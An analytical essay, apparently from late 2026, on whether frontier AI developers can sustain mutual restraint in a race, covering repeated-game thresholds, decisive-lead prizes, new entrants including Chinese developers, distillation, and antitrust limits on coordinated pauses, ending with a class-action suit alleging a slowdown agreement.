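If the prize is worth 80 points and racing raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, qW is 8. The threshold then rises from 0.5 to 10/12, or 0.83.

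| Expected gain from the prize (qW) | Threshold | Highest chance of ending per round, with d at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 4% |
| 36 | 0.95 | 0% |

If the prize for a decisive lead is worth more than 36 points, which is what a developer earns from twelve rounds of mutual restraint, no threat can sustain restraint, even if the game is sure to continue. A prize that might include control of much of the world economy could easily be worth more than that. The prize is therefore a more serious problem for restraint than uncertainty about when the game will end.

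The size of q depends partly on how soon rivals respond. A developer that sprints unnoticed for a year improves its chances much more than one whose rivals respond within a month. Quick detection therefore helps here too, as long as it comes before the lead is decisive.

### A catastrophe would take the prize too

Racing might lead to a catastrophe that harms the racer too. If it adds a probability k of losing D, the temptation payoff is T + qW − kD. With qW at 8, an expected loss of 8 points cancels the prize and returns the threshold to 0.5. An expected loss of 10, such as a 2% chance of losing 500, reduces the temptation payoff to 3, the same as the reward for mutual restraint. The developer then gains nothing by betraying a restrained rival, even if they will never meet again.

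Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model around this trade-off. Two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model has four possible outcomes:

- If a catastrophe would be costly enough, both countries pause.
- If they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are almost level.
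- In some intermediate cases, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so.
- In others, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage or when there is doubt that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues thought the scope for a self-interested pause was limited when they wrote, but growing as more people came to fear losing control of AI.

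This reply is sound if decision-makers believe in the danger and take all of the potential harm into account. Companies are less likely than countries to consider all of the harm, because they can lose no more than they are worth. Anthropic and OpenAI are also in a close race, which is the situation where racing is most likely in Roussel and colleagues' model.

### When knowledge carries over

The calculations above treat each round as a fresh start, but developers keep what they have learned. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models knowledge that accumulates from round to round. Two countries begin with a knowledge gap between them and decide in each round whether to do research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both. Each advance at the frontier has the same chance,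 θ, of producing "transformative AI", which ends the game. The winner then benefits in every later round, and the loser is harmed in every later round.

Without an agreement, the two countries usually race, although the laggard may drop out if it falls too far behind. But they can also agree that the laggard will stop its research and the leader will hand over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap the same. If either side breaks the agreement, they race from then on. While it holds, the leader is sure to win, the laggard gets useful knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

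Backward induction rules out a deal in which the leader pays the laggard in installments to stay out of the race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement.

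Whether the bargain is possible depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up. If those benefits are larger and the final prize is also large, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is. The leader may then offer a bargain, but only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and the laggard accepts only if it isn't so close that it would rather try to win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If the ordinary benefits are larger still, nothing prevents the race.

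This is a counterexample to the strongest form of the objection, because the two sides cooperate even though both know that the game will end with a prize for one of them. They can cooperate even if neither can monitor the other perfectly. But the laggard has to concede the prize, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is likely to do while they are nearly level. The bargain better fits a leader and a developer some way behind it. The leader also keeps going as fast as before, so the bargain isn't a form of pacing.

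### How long do leads last?

The objection depends on a lead that rivals can't close. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have challenged the assumption that winning the race would bring such a lead, and the history of released models supports their challenge so far. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of capability. According to Globaia, the best score on that index rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026, and the top position passed from one company to another 12 times in that period, about once every four months.

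In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record alone (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Leads also vary by subject. Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering, which may matter more for speeding up AI research (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

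These scores come mostly from released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford's reminder that companies have stronger models they have not released. A developer may therefore not know how far behind it is.

A lead that is short in time can also be large in capability. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap of 8 points, so the frontier was moving at roughly 2 points a month. Suppose AI made the leader's progress ten times as fast, and a rival followed the same path four months later. The gap would reach 80 points, more than the 52 points that separate GPT-4 from the best model of late 2026. Even so, the lead would be decisive only if the leader could use those four months to stop the rival from catching up.

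### Is AI research speeding up?

How far ahead a four-month lead puts a developer therefore depends on how much AI accelerates research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. The best outside evidence is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. But the estimated speed-up falls from 2x to 1.4x if the analysis includes other companies' models.

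*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must have multiplied researchers' work for progress to double in speed. Progress comes partly from computing power, whose growth AI had not sped up, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers and experiments, and experiments also need computing power. A simple model that weights researchers and experiments equally therefore implies that AI multiplied researchers' work by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settled on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

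In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) found strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments hadn't prevented a doubling, but it could still limit later progress. Some improvements also work only in very large training runs, so better researchers can't find them without more chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) concluded that this would probably slow progress only slightly.

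OpenAI's data suggest a sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), uses the scores OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

That doesn't mean AI is now improving seven times as fast. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggested that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. A catch-up of that kind would not continue at the same rate. Mowshowitz also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubted it himself.

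Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. To explain the gap, METR suggested in a research note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). This is only a hypothesis, but the loss data are still weaker evidence of a runaway lead than the factor of seven makes them appear.

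Anthropic's acceleration also has a less alarming interpretation. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the lead passed from one to the other. If that fully explains the acceleration, it came from a method that rivals could copy and gave no one a permanent lead.

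These two kinds of evidence affect different parts of the calculation. Suppose a round lasts six months and d is 0.95. Without a prize, restraint can hold unless the developers think the chance of a decisive lead within a year is above about 72%. With qW at 8, the limit is about 23%. A developer might think that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within a year, and that the first company to build it would then have a 30% chance of gaining a decisive lead. The combined chance is 15%, which is below the 23% limit, so restraint can still hold. If the second figure is 50%, the combined chance rises to 25%, which is too high for restraint to hold.

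The frequent changes of leader are a reason to keep the second figure low, but the evidence of acceleration is a reason to raise both figures. The evidence of acceleration was also newer, so the objection became stronger during 2026, although no developer had shown a lead that its rivals couldn't close. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. A company that expected to be out of its rivals' reach within months might have had less interest in shared measures. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't expect such a lead, because publishing the scores did little to slow it down.

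### Restraint before the last stage

If restraint is hardest near the end, developers could try to secure it earlier. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Kaplan wanted measures to help developers avoid recursive self-improvement in which AI builds better AI without human oversight. A limit that held before that point would slow the arrival of the decisive round.

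Starting early doesn't defeat backward induction if everyone expects the limit to collapse later. The early years have to change the later game, for example by putting evaluators in place, making cheating easier to detect, or producing safety research that lowers the risk of a catastrophe. But Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. The most useful time for safety research may therefore come shortly before restraint is hardest to sustain.

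A limit can also make the final temptation worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warned that under a cap on perplexity, companies would keep discovering better methods that they couldn't fully use. A company that broke the cap could then apply them all and nearly catch up to where it would have been without a limit. If each round under the cap adds one point to the temptation payoff, the threshold for restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.75 after four rounds and 0.83 after eight.

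Larsen and colleagues still favoured a cap because the time it gained could outweigh the drawbacks of later catch-up. They preferred a cap that also limited research into better methods, so that developers would have less unused progress to exploit. Without that limit, the other developers would also have unused discoveries and could retaliate just as quickly if they found out in time.

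## Can restraint survive the entry of new developers?

A cap on perplexity, or any other limit, binds only the developers that accept it. While they hold back, a company that has not accepted the limit can keep improving its models and move closer to the frontier each month. It can then offer customers and investors the progress that the others have delayed.

Newcomers are also harder to deter than established rivals. A developer with few customers loses little if the others respond by racing. Ivaldi and colleagues derived a rule for two unequal firms under which a firm with 5% of the market cooperates only if its discount factor is at least 0.95. A newcomer also has no record of keeping promises. Even if it joins sincerely, it makes the group larger, which raises the discount factor that restraint requires.

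The prospect of entry can weaken restraint before anyone arrives. Suppose that in each round a newcomer might reach the frontier and race regardless of what the others do, after which everyone races and gets P. For two developers following grim trigger, this risk has the same effect as the risk of a decisive lead ending the game, so with d at 0.95, restraint can again survive a risk of up to about 47% a round. If each round carries a 30% chance of a decisive lead and a 30% chance of entry, restraint could survive either risk alone but not both, because 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.47, below the 0.5 needed to sustain it.

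This calculation assumes that newcomers will not exercise restraint. But a company that reaches the frontier has customers and a future to protect, so it may come to prefer restraint as much as the others do.

### Who has arrived since 2023

The clearest case of entry is xAI, which Musk founded in 2023. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's capability index, the same as OpenAI's o3. xAI reached that level largely by spending heavily on computation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation as training GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later and which scored 150.

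The Chinese company DeepSeek built models that were nearly as capable for less money. According to SemiAnalysis, its V3 model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after the latter came out. A month later, DeepSeek's R1 scored well above GPT-4 on the same Epoch AI index, with about a fifth of GPT-4's training computation.

The positions of other followers have also changed. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the leading open-weight models, once almost always Meta's, all came from China by early 2026. In April 2026, Meta released a closed model that came close to the frontier. Thinking Machines, an American newcomer, published a large open-weight model in July, according to the investor Tunguz.

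The table gives some of Epoch AI's scores from the spring of 2026.

| Developer | Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 157 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | April 2026 | 150 |
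| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150 |

Four developers were within 5 points of the lead, and at least three more were within 10. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the top four is uncertain. How many of these developers count as players matters a good deal, because in laboratory experiments pairs often show restraint and groups of four almost never do.

If xAI is the only newcomer to have caught up with the leaders since 2023, one developer has done so in about eight half-year rounds, a chance of roughly 12% a round. This is far below the 47% limit. But if racing also improves a developer's chance of winning a large final prize (qW at 8 in the earlier example), the limit falls to about 12%, the same as the estimated chance of entry. That estimate is crude, and it comes from years in which the leaders were racing, whereas restraint would make entry easier.

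### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag as the time since the leaders reached the follower's current capability. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The gap for open-weight models is usually shorter. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

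The gap is wider in some of the abilities that matter for safety. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for cyber capabilities was six to seven months. A British government institute had earlier estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

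Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, caused alarm. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that only ten weeks earlier, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Yet the October measurement, which covers open-weight models from any country, falls within Amodei's range. A trailing developer can nearly match the leaders on many tests and still be half a year behind on those that matter most for a pacing agreement.

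None of these figures measures how long a follower would need to reach today's frontier. It may take longer than the measured gap, because AI is speeding up the leaders' research more than the follower's. But if the leaders stop, the follower will have caught up with them once it reaches that frontier.

### What keeps others out

Money is the most obvious barrier to entry. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that models once cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and that costs were now moving through $100 million and $1 billion towards $10 billion. Training runs are only part of the bill, because developers use most of their computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that leading developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two well-known Chinese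 developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

Hiring researchers is another barrier to entry. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leading developers can also make more use of the best AI systems in their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered this advantage small but expected it to grow.

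Several things lower these barriers:

- **Methods spread.** A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced a model trained to reason at length, several other developers followed within months.
- **Rivals' models can serve as teachers.** A developer can collect a leading model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice often called distillation. DeepSeek's R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Google has complained of an actor that sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts for this purpose, according to Fast Company Middle East.
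- **A given capability gets cheaper.** Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index five months later, with perhaps a tenth of the computation. Models that run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier of a year earlier, or less.

Epoch AI weakly guessed that distillation reduces a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it. Copying and the movement of researchers help followers less than one might expect, because the leaders can copy too. The barrier to entry is therefore high at the frontier and much lower a few months behind it. Stanford's 2026 AI Index shows the same pattern. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary, American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, yet the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one.

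Most of this protection depends on the leaders continuing to advance, which is a problem for a pacing agreement. Distillation can't take a follower past the model it learns from, but it can help the follower catch up with a leader that has stopped. The leaders could perhaps discourage newcomers by keeping a stronger model in reserve, ready to release if anyone came close, because few investors would put up billions of dollars to compete with it. That would work if the agreement limited only the release of models, but not if it limited their development, because the leaders would then have no stronger model to hold back.

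### Developers in China

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are already only a few months behind the frontier, so it is too late for high costs to prevent their entry. They answer to a different government, and an understanding among American companies needn't include them. The six signatories Gan lists for the White House accord (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) are all American.

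*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states the resulting objection in its title. Amodei takes the worry seriously. The September essay put coordination among companies in democracies before coordination with authoritarian governments, whose compliance would be hard to verify. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt to AI development, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to critics: the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to hold China back, and Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial.

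Export controls on chips therefore serve as a barrier to entry that a government maintains and the developers could not build themselves. How well they work is disputed. The United States imposed controls on the most powerful training chips in October 2022, and Chinese developers went on to build what are now the leading open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces this history. The controls have probably kept the Chinese developers behind, but they may also make China less willing to join a pacing agreement.

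Restraint might also survive without China's agreement. *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, points out that people often claim both that Chinese developers advance by copying American models and that they would overtake American developers if American models stopped improving. These claims fit together badly. If the first is true, slowing progress on American models would slow Chinese ones too.

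How much protection this gives depends on how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. Suppose the follower trails the leader by 8 points, the gap Epoch AI measured for open-weight models, and both gain 2 points a month. Suppose also that when the leader slows, the copied part of the follower's progress slows in proportion and the rest continues as before.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Catches up if the leader halves its speed | Catches up if the leader stops |
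|---|---|---|
| None | After 8 months | After 4 months |
| Half | After 16 months | After 8 months |
| Three-quarters | After 32 months | After 16 months |

A one-year pause would therefore preserve an American lead only if at least two-thirds of Chinese progress came from copying. These figures probably overstate how much of its lead the leader would keep, because a follower can still learn from models that are already public. Nobody has measured well how much Chinese progress comes from copying. *America First* calls its own argument speculation and proposes measuring this share. It also notes that Chinese developers have pioneered techniques that American developers now use.

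If the share turns out to be high, the leaders could penalize an outsider by restricting access to their best models or releasing them later. This would slow a developer that depends on copying, without any leader giving up its own restraint. But it would be useless against the developers they would most need to deter, those that could manage without copying.

In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not limit how fast anyone develops AI, but governments that report accidents to each other would have at least some record of cooperation to build on.

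### Binding only the frontier

In a post on X, Amodei said Anthropic prefers a form of pacing that slows the very best models without restricting developers that are catching up. This keeps the group small and avoids the need for everyone's agreement, since a company well behind the frontier has nothing to promise and nobody needs to watch it. It also matches Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which the follower races until it draws level.

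Restraint puts the leader at a disadvantage. Amodei said in the post that such a rule hurts the frontier companies' business and helps challengers. The September essay was more optimistic, claiming that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". The leaders can keep both for a while if they slow together and the followers are too far behind to reach the limit before it rises. With a gap of four to seven months, a slowdown long enough to matter would probably use up most of the lead.

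Anthropic has offered to give up much less on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it had delayed its next model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the waiting period hopelessly short, and assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic is six model generations from a critical level of capability. Six waits would total 84 days, less than the shortest gap Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models. A delay that short gives competitors little chance to overtake Anthropic, but it also gives safety researchers little time.

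Longer delays would let more followers reach the frontier, and each of them would then have to stop for restraint to hold. In the worked example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that its one rival will do the same after catching up. If the leader instead faces several followers who decide independently, and needs the same 17% chance that all of them stop, it must put the chance at about 55% for each of three followers, or 70% for each of five. These figures are rough because the model has only two firms, but they show how quickly the trust needed in each follower rises as more catch up.

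Whether restraint survives also depends on what "the frontier" means. Anthropic's pledge covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If that means the best model in the industry, the duty passes to whoever is ahead, and a developer can escape it by staying just behind. Nothing then stops the frontier from advancing gradually as the lead changes hands. A fixed limit, such as a level of dangerous capability that no model may exceed until safeguards improve, is harder to agree on, but unlike a relative one, it gives developers a point at which to stop as they catch up.

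Either version leaves the followers' models unrestricted, even though they can be dangerous too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. Restricting only frontier models therefore makes most sense for dangers that appear first in the most advanced systems, such as loss of control, and at best delays the danger from misuse.

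### Restraint or exclusion?

Restraint is easier to sustain in a smaller group, so companies that sincerely want it have a reason to keep newcomers out, as do companies that merely want less competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a race driven by commercial pressure is dangerous, but objected to the industry policing itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

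Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported rules that burden the largest developers and spare their challengers. He says SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, exempts any company below a threshold of $500 million. He has also argued that AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because the best models need so much computing power. That may be right, but an incumbent's assurances can't settle the matter, and the design of the rule is better evidence.

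| Design choice | Restrains the leaders | Protects the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Who must slow down | Developers above a capability limit | Anyone who wants to start |
| Who sets the limit | An independent body | The leading companies |
| How a newcomer qualifies | By passing published tests | By winning the members' approval |
| What compliance costs | More for more capable models | The same for everyone |

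The last row matters because a fixed cost burdens large developers less than small ones. A testing programme that costs $20 million adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Public funding for tests, or fees that rise with the size of the run, would remove most of the large developers' advantage.

The gap between leaders and followers would also help show whether a pacing rule is working. If the leaders are really slowing down and followers are free to catch up, the gap should shrink. If it stays the same or widens, either the leaders aren't slowing down or something is holding the followers back, and an outside body should find out which.

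Some measures would be hard to classify even then. Blocking distillation, for example, both protects the leaders' profits and stops outsiders from undoing a pause. Open entry can also increase risk. In Gan's calibrated cases where every developer adds a fixed hazard, more developers meant more total risk even when each did less research. A rule that lets every newcomer join the frontier is fairer but probably more dangerous, unless newcomers have to stop at the same limit as everyone else.

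Whether a developer must stop should therefore depend on what its model can do. An exemption for small companies protects competition, but a company with little revenue could still build a very capable model. A threshold based on training computation could also miss capable models, since DeepSeek overtook GPT-4 with a fifth of the computation.

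## Does antitrust law allow developers to coordinate?

A developer may slow down on its own, but antitrust law becomes a problem when the developer wants its rivals to slow down too, because competitors who agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel. Whether the law allows joint restraint depends more on how the developers arrive at it than on their reasons for it.

### What the law forbids

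Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must therefore prove that two or more companies made an agreement. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

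If an agreement is illegal per se, courts can condemn it without considering the reasons for it, however good. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives two examples from AI that courts could treat this way. Developers might agree not to undercut one another's prices, so that they can all afford safety research. Or they might agree that one will serve businesses and another consumers, to avoid duplicating work.

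A joint pause resembles a restriction on output, since the developers would agree to stop making something that customers want. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that such agreements are so likely to harm competition that courts ordinarily treat them as illegal per se. The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason to college football, because teams can't play one another unless they agree on rules, though the NCAA still lost. That reasoning fits a pause poorly, because AI companies can sell models without agreeing to one. Courts may still hesitate to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience of, and a pause triggered by a dangerous test result would be unfamiliar to them.

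Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association banned its members from competitive bidding. It argued that competing on price would lead to poor and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the association couldn't defend its ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in engineering. AI developers would be making nearly the same argument if they defended an agreement to coordinate by saying that racing leads to unsafe models.

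Developers could argue that a pause helps competition, perhaps because customers will only buy AI that has passed a common safety test. That would be a better reason for a shared test than for a halt to training. They could also argue that AI is different in kind. Felstead noted that the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had never dealt with the companies, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause.

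A sympathetic administration in Washington can't guarantee that a pause is legally safe to join, so few company lawyers would want to rely on one. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

European Union law has a similar ban. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers looser "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and it lists limits on technical development as an example of what is banned. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. A 2023 regulation treats joint research favourably, partly because it can bring new products to market sooner, whereas a pause would delay them.

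### Acting alike without agreeing

Tacit coordination is generally lawful because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected their complaint because each company might have stayed out for reasons of its own. By the same logic, OpenAI could notice that Anthropic had delayed a model, conclude that it could delay its own without falling behind, and do so. A company may also follow tit for tat, as long as it adopts the strategy independently.

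Cartels rarely sign contracts, so plaintiffs often ask courts to infer an agreement from circumstances such as a public invitation that rivals answered, regular meetings, or an exchange of private plans. Anthropic's offer to slow down if other developers verifiably do the same is a borderline case. By itself, it states one company's policy, but if the others answer that they will slow down too, a plaintiff can describe the exchange as an offer and an acceptance.

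In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead's 2025 paper points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Carrying out the whole promise might therefore create an agreement to restrict output.

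The legal risk also depends on what companies tell one another. A developer that publishes the test result at which it will stop gives its rivals a focal point without asking them for anything. Privately exchanging release dates or pricing plans is much riskier. Even safety testing can reveal commercial secrets if it gives a rival access to an unreleased model. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have done this because they feared regulators.

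The law therefore leaves developers free to coordinate tacitly, which in market experiments often worked for pairs but almost never for groups of four. If Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers that matter, they may be able to coordinate within current law. Four or more developers would have a much greater need for the conversations that create legal risk.

### Four ways to organise a pause

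Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, in which developers stop work when a model shows a dangerous capability. The table lists the versions in order of legal risk, following Felstead's 2025 assessment.

| Version | What commits a developer to stop | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Little |
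| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Intermediate |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable |

In the version with a mutual auditor, the developers sign no contracts with one another. Each hires the auditor to test its models and promises to stop if one fails. But each also promises to stop certain work if another developer's model fails, so one company's test result restricts what its competitors produce. A court could therefore treat the separate contracts as a single joint restriction. Independent tests with fixed pass marks would leave no room for bargaining, which would strengthen the case for judging the arrangement under the rule of reason.

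Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause hold also prove that an agreement exists. Developers can use commitments to predict what their rivals will do, but a court can also use them to establish what the companies agreed. A duty to notify the others shortens the detection lag, but it also creates a record of competitors telling one another when to stop. Verification and penalties are evidence that the companies meant the arrangement to bind them. A plaintiff would look for much the same evidence in a price-fixing case.

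Punishments milder than racing also raise antitrust problems. If a developer that broke a pause had to hold back its next model as a penalty, the companies would be deciding among themselves who may sell what. If they instead excluded the offender from joint research, it could accuse them of a boycott. Racing in response is the safest punishment under antitrust law, because it is ordinary competition, but it is also the most likely to cause a disaster.

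Legal risk makes restraint harder to sustain even if nobody sues. Suppose that keeping an agreement exposes each developer to expected legal costs of c points a round. Mutual restraint is then worth R − c, and the grim-trigger threshold becomes

$$d \ge \frac{T-R+c}{T-P}.$$

With the standard payoffs, an expected cost of 0.4 points raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. If that cost is damages and the court triples them, c rises to 1.2 and the threshold to 0.8. At a cost of 2 points, keeping the agreement is worth no more than racing. A developer might therefore refuse to join a pause that it could probably have defended in court.

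### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (run by Elon Musk) in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they make a single claim under section 1, that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

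Most of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. According to Levine (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, they allege that Amodei proposed the agreement in an essay on 12 September and that Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Hassabis publicly accepted it the same day. They also allege that company representatives had met privately and regularly since July, and that OpenAI's head of global policy confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

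The claimed harm is unusual too. Subscribers' bills didn't go up, but the plaintiffs say subscribers pay for continuing improvements as well as for today's model. If the companies agree to slow those improvements, subscribers get less for the same money. The plaintiffs call the difference a quality-adjusted overcharge. Suppose competition would have made a subscription worth $2 a month more to each of 10 million subscribers. The overcharge would be $240 million a year, or $720 million in tripled damages.

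Proving such a figure would be hard, because it would require estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs concede that no effect on products has appeared yet, since models take months to develop, but argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models.

The companies could argue that their leaders merely expressed a common opinion. Agreeing that AI should advance more slowly doesn't settle how much more slowly, starting when, or who would check. That vagueness may help them in court, but it also prevents rivals from telling whether one of them has kept its word. The alleged meetings could matter more than the public statements if the companies discussed specific limits there.

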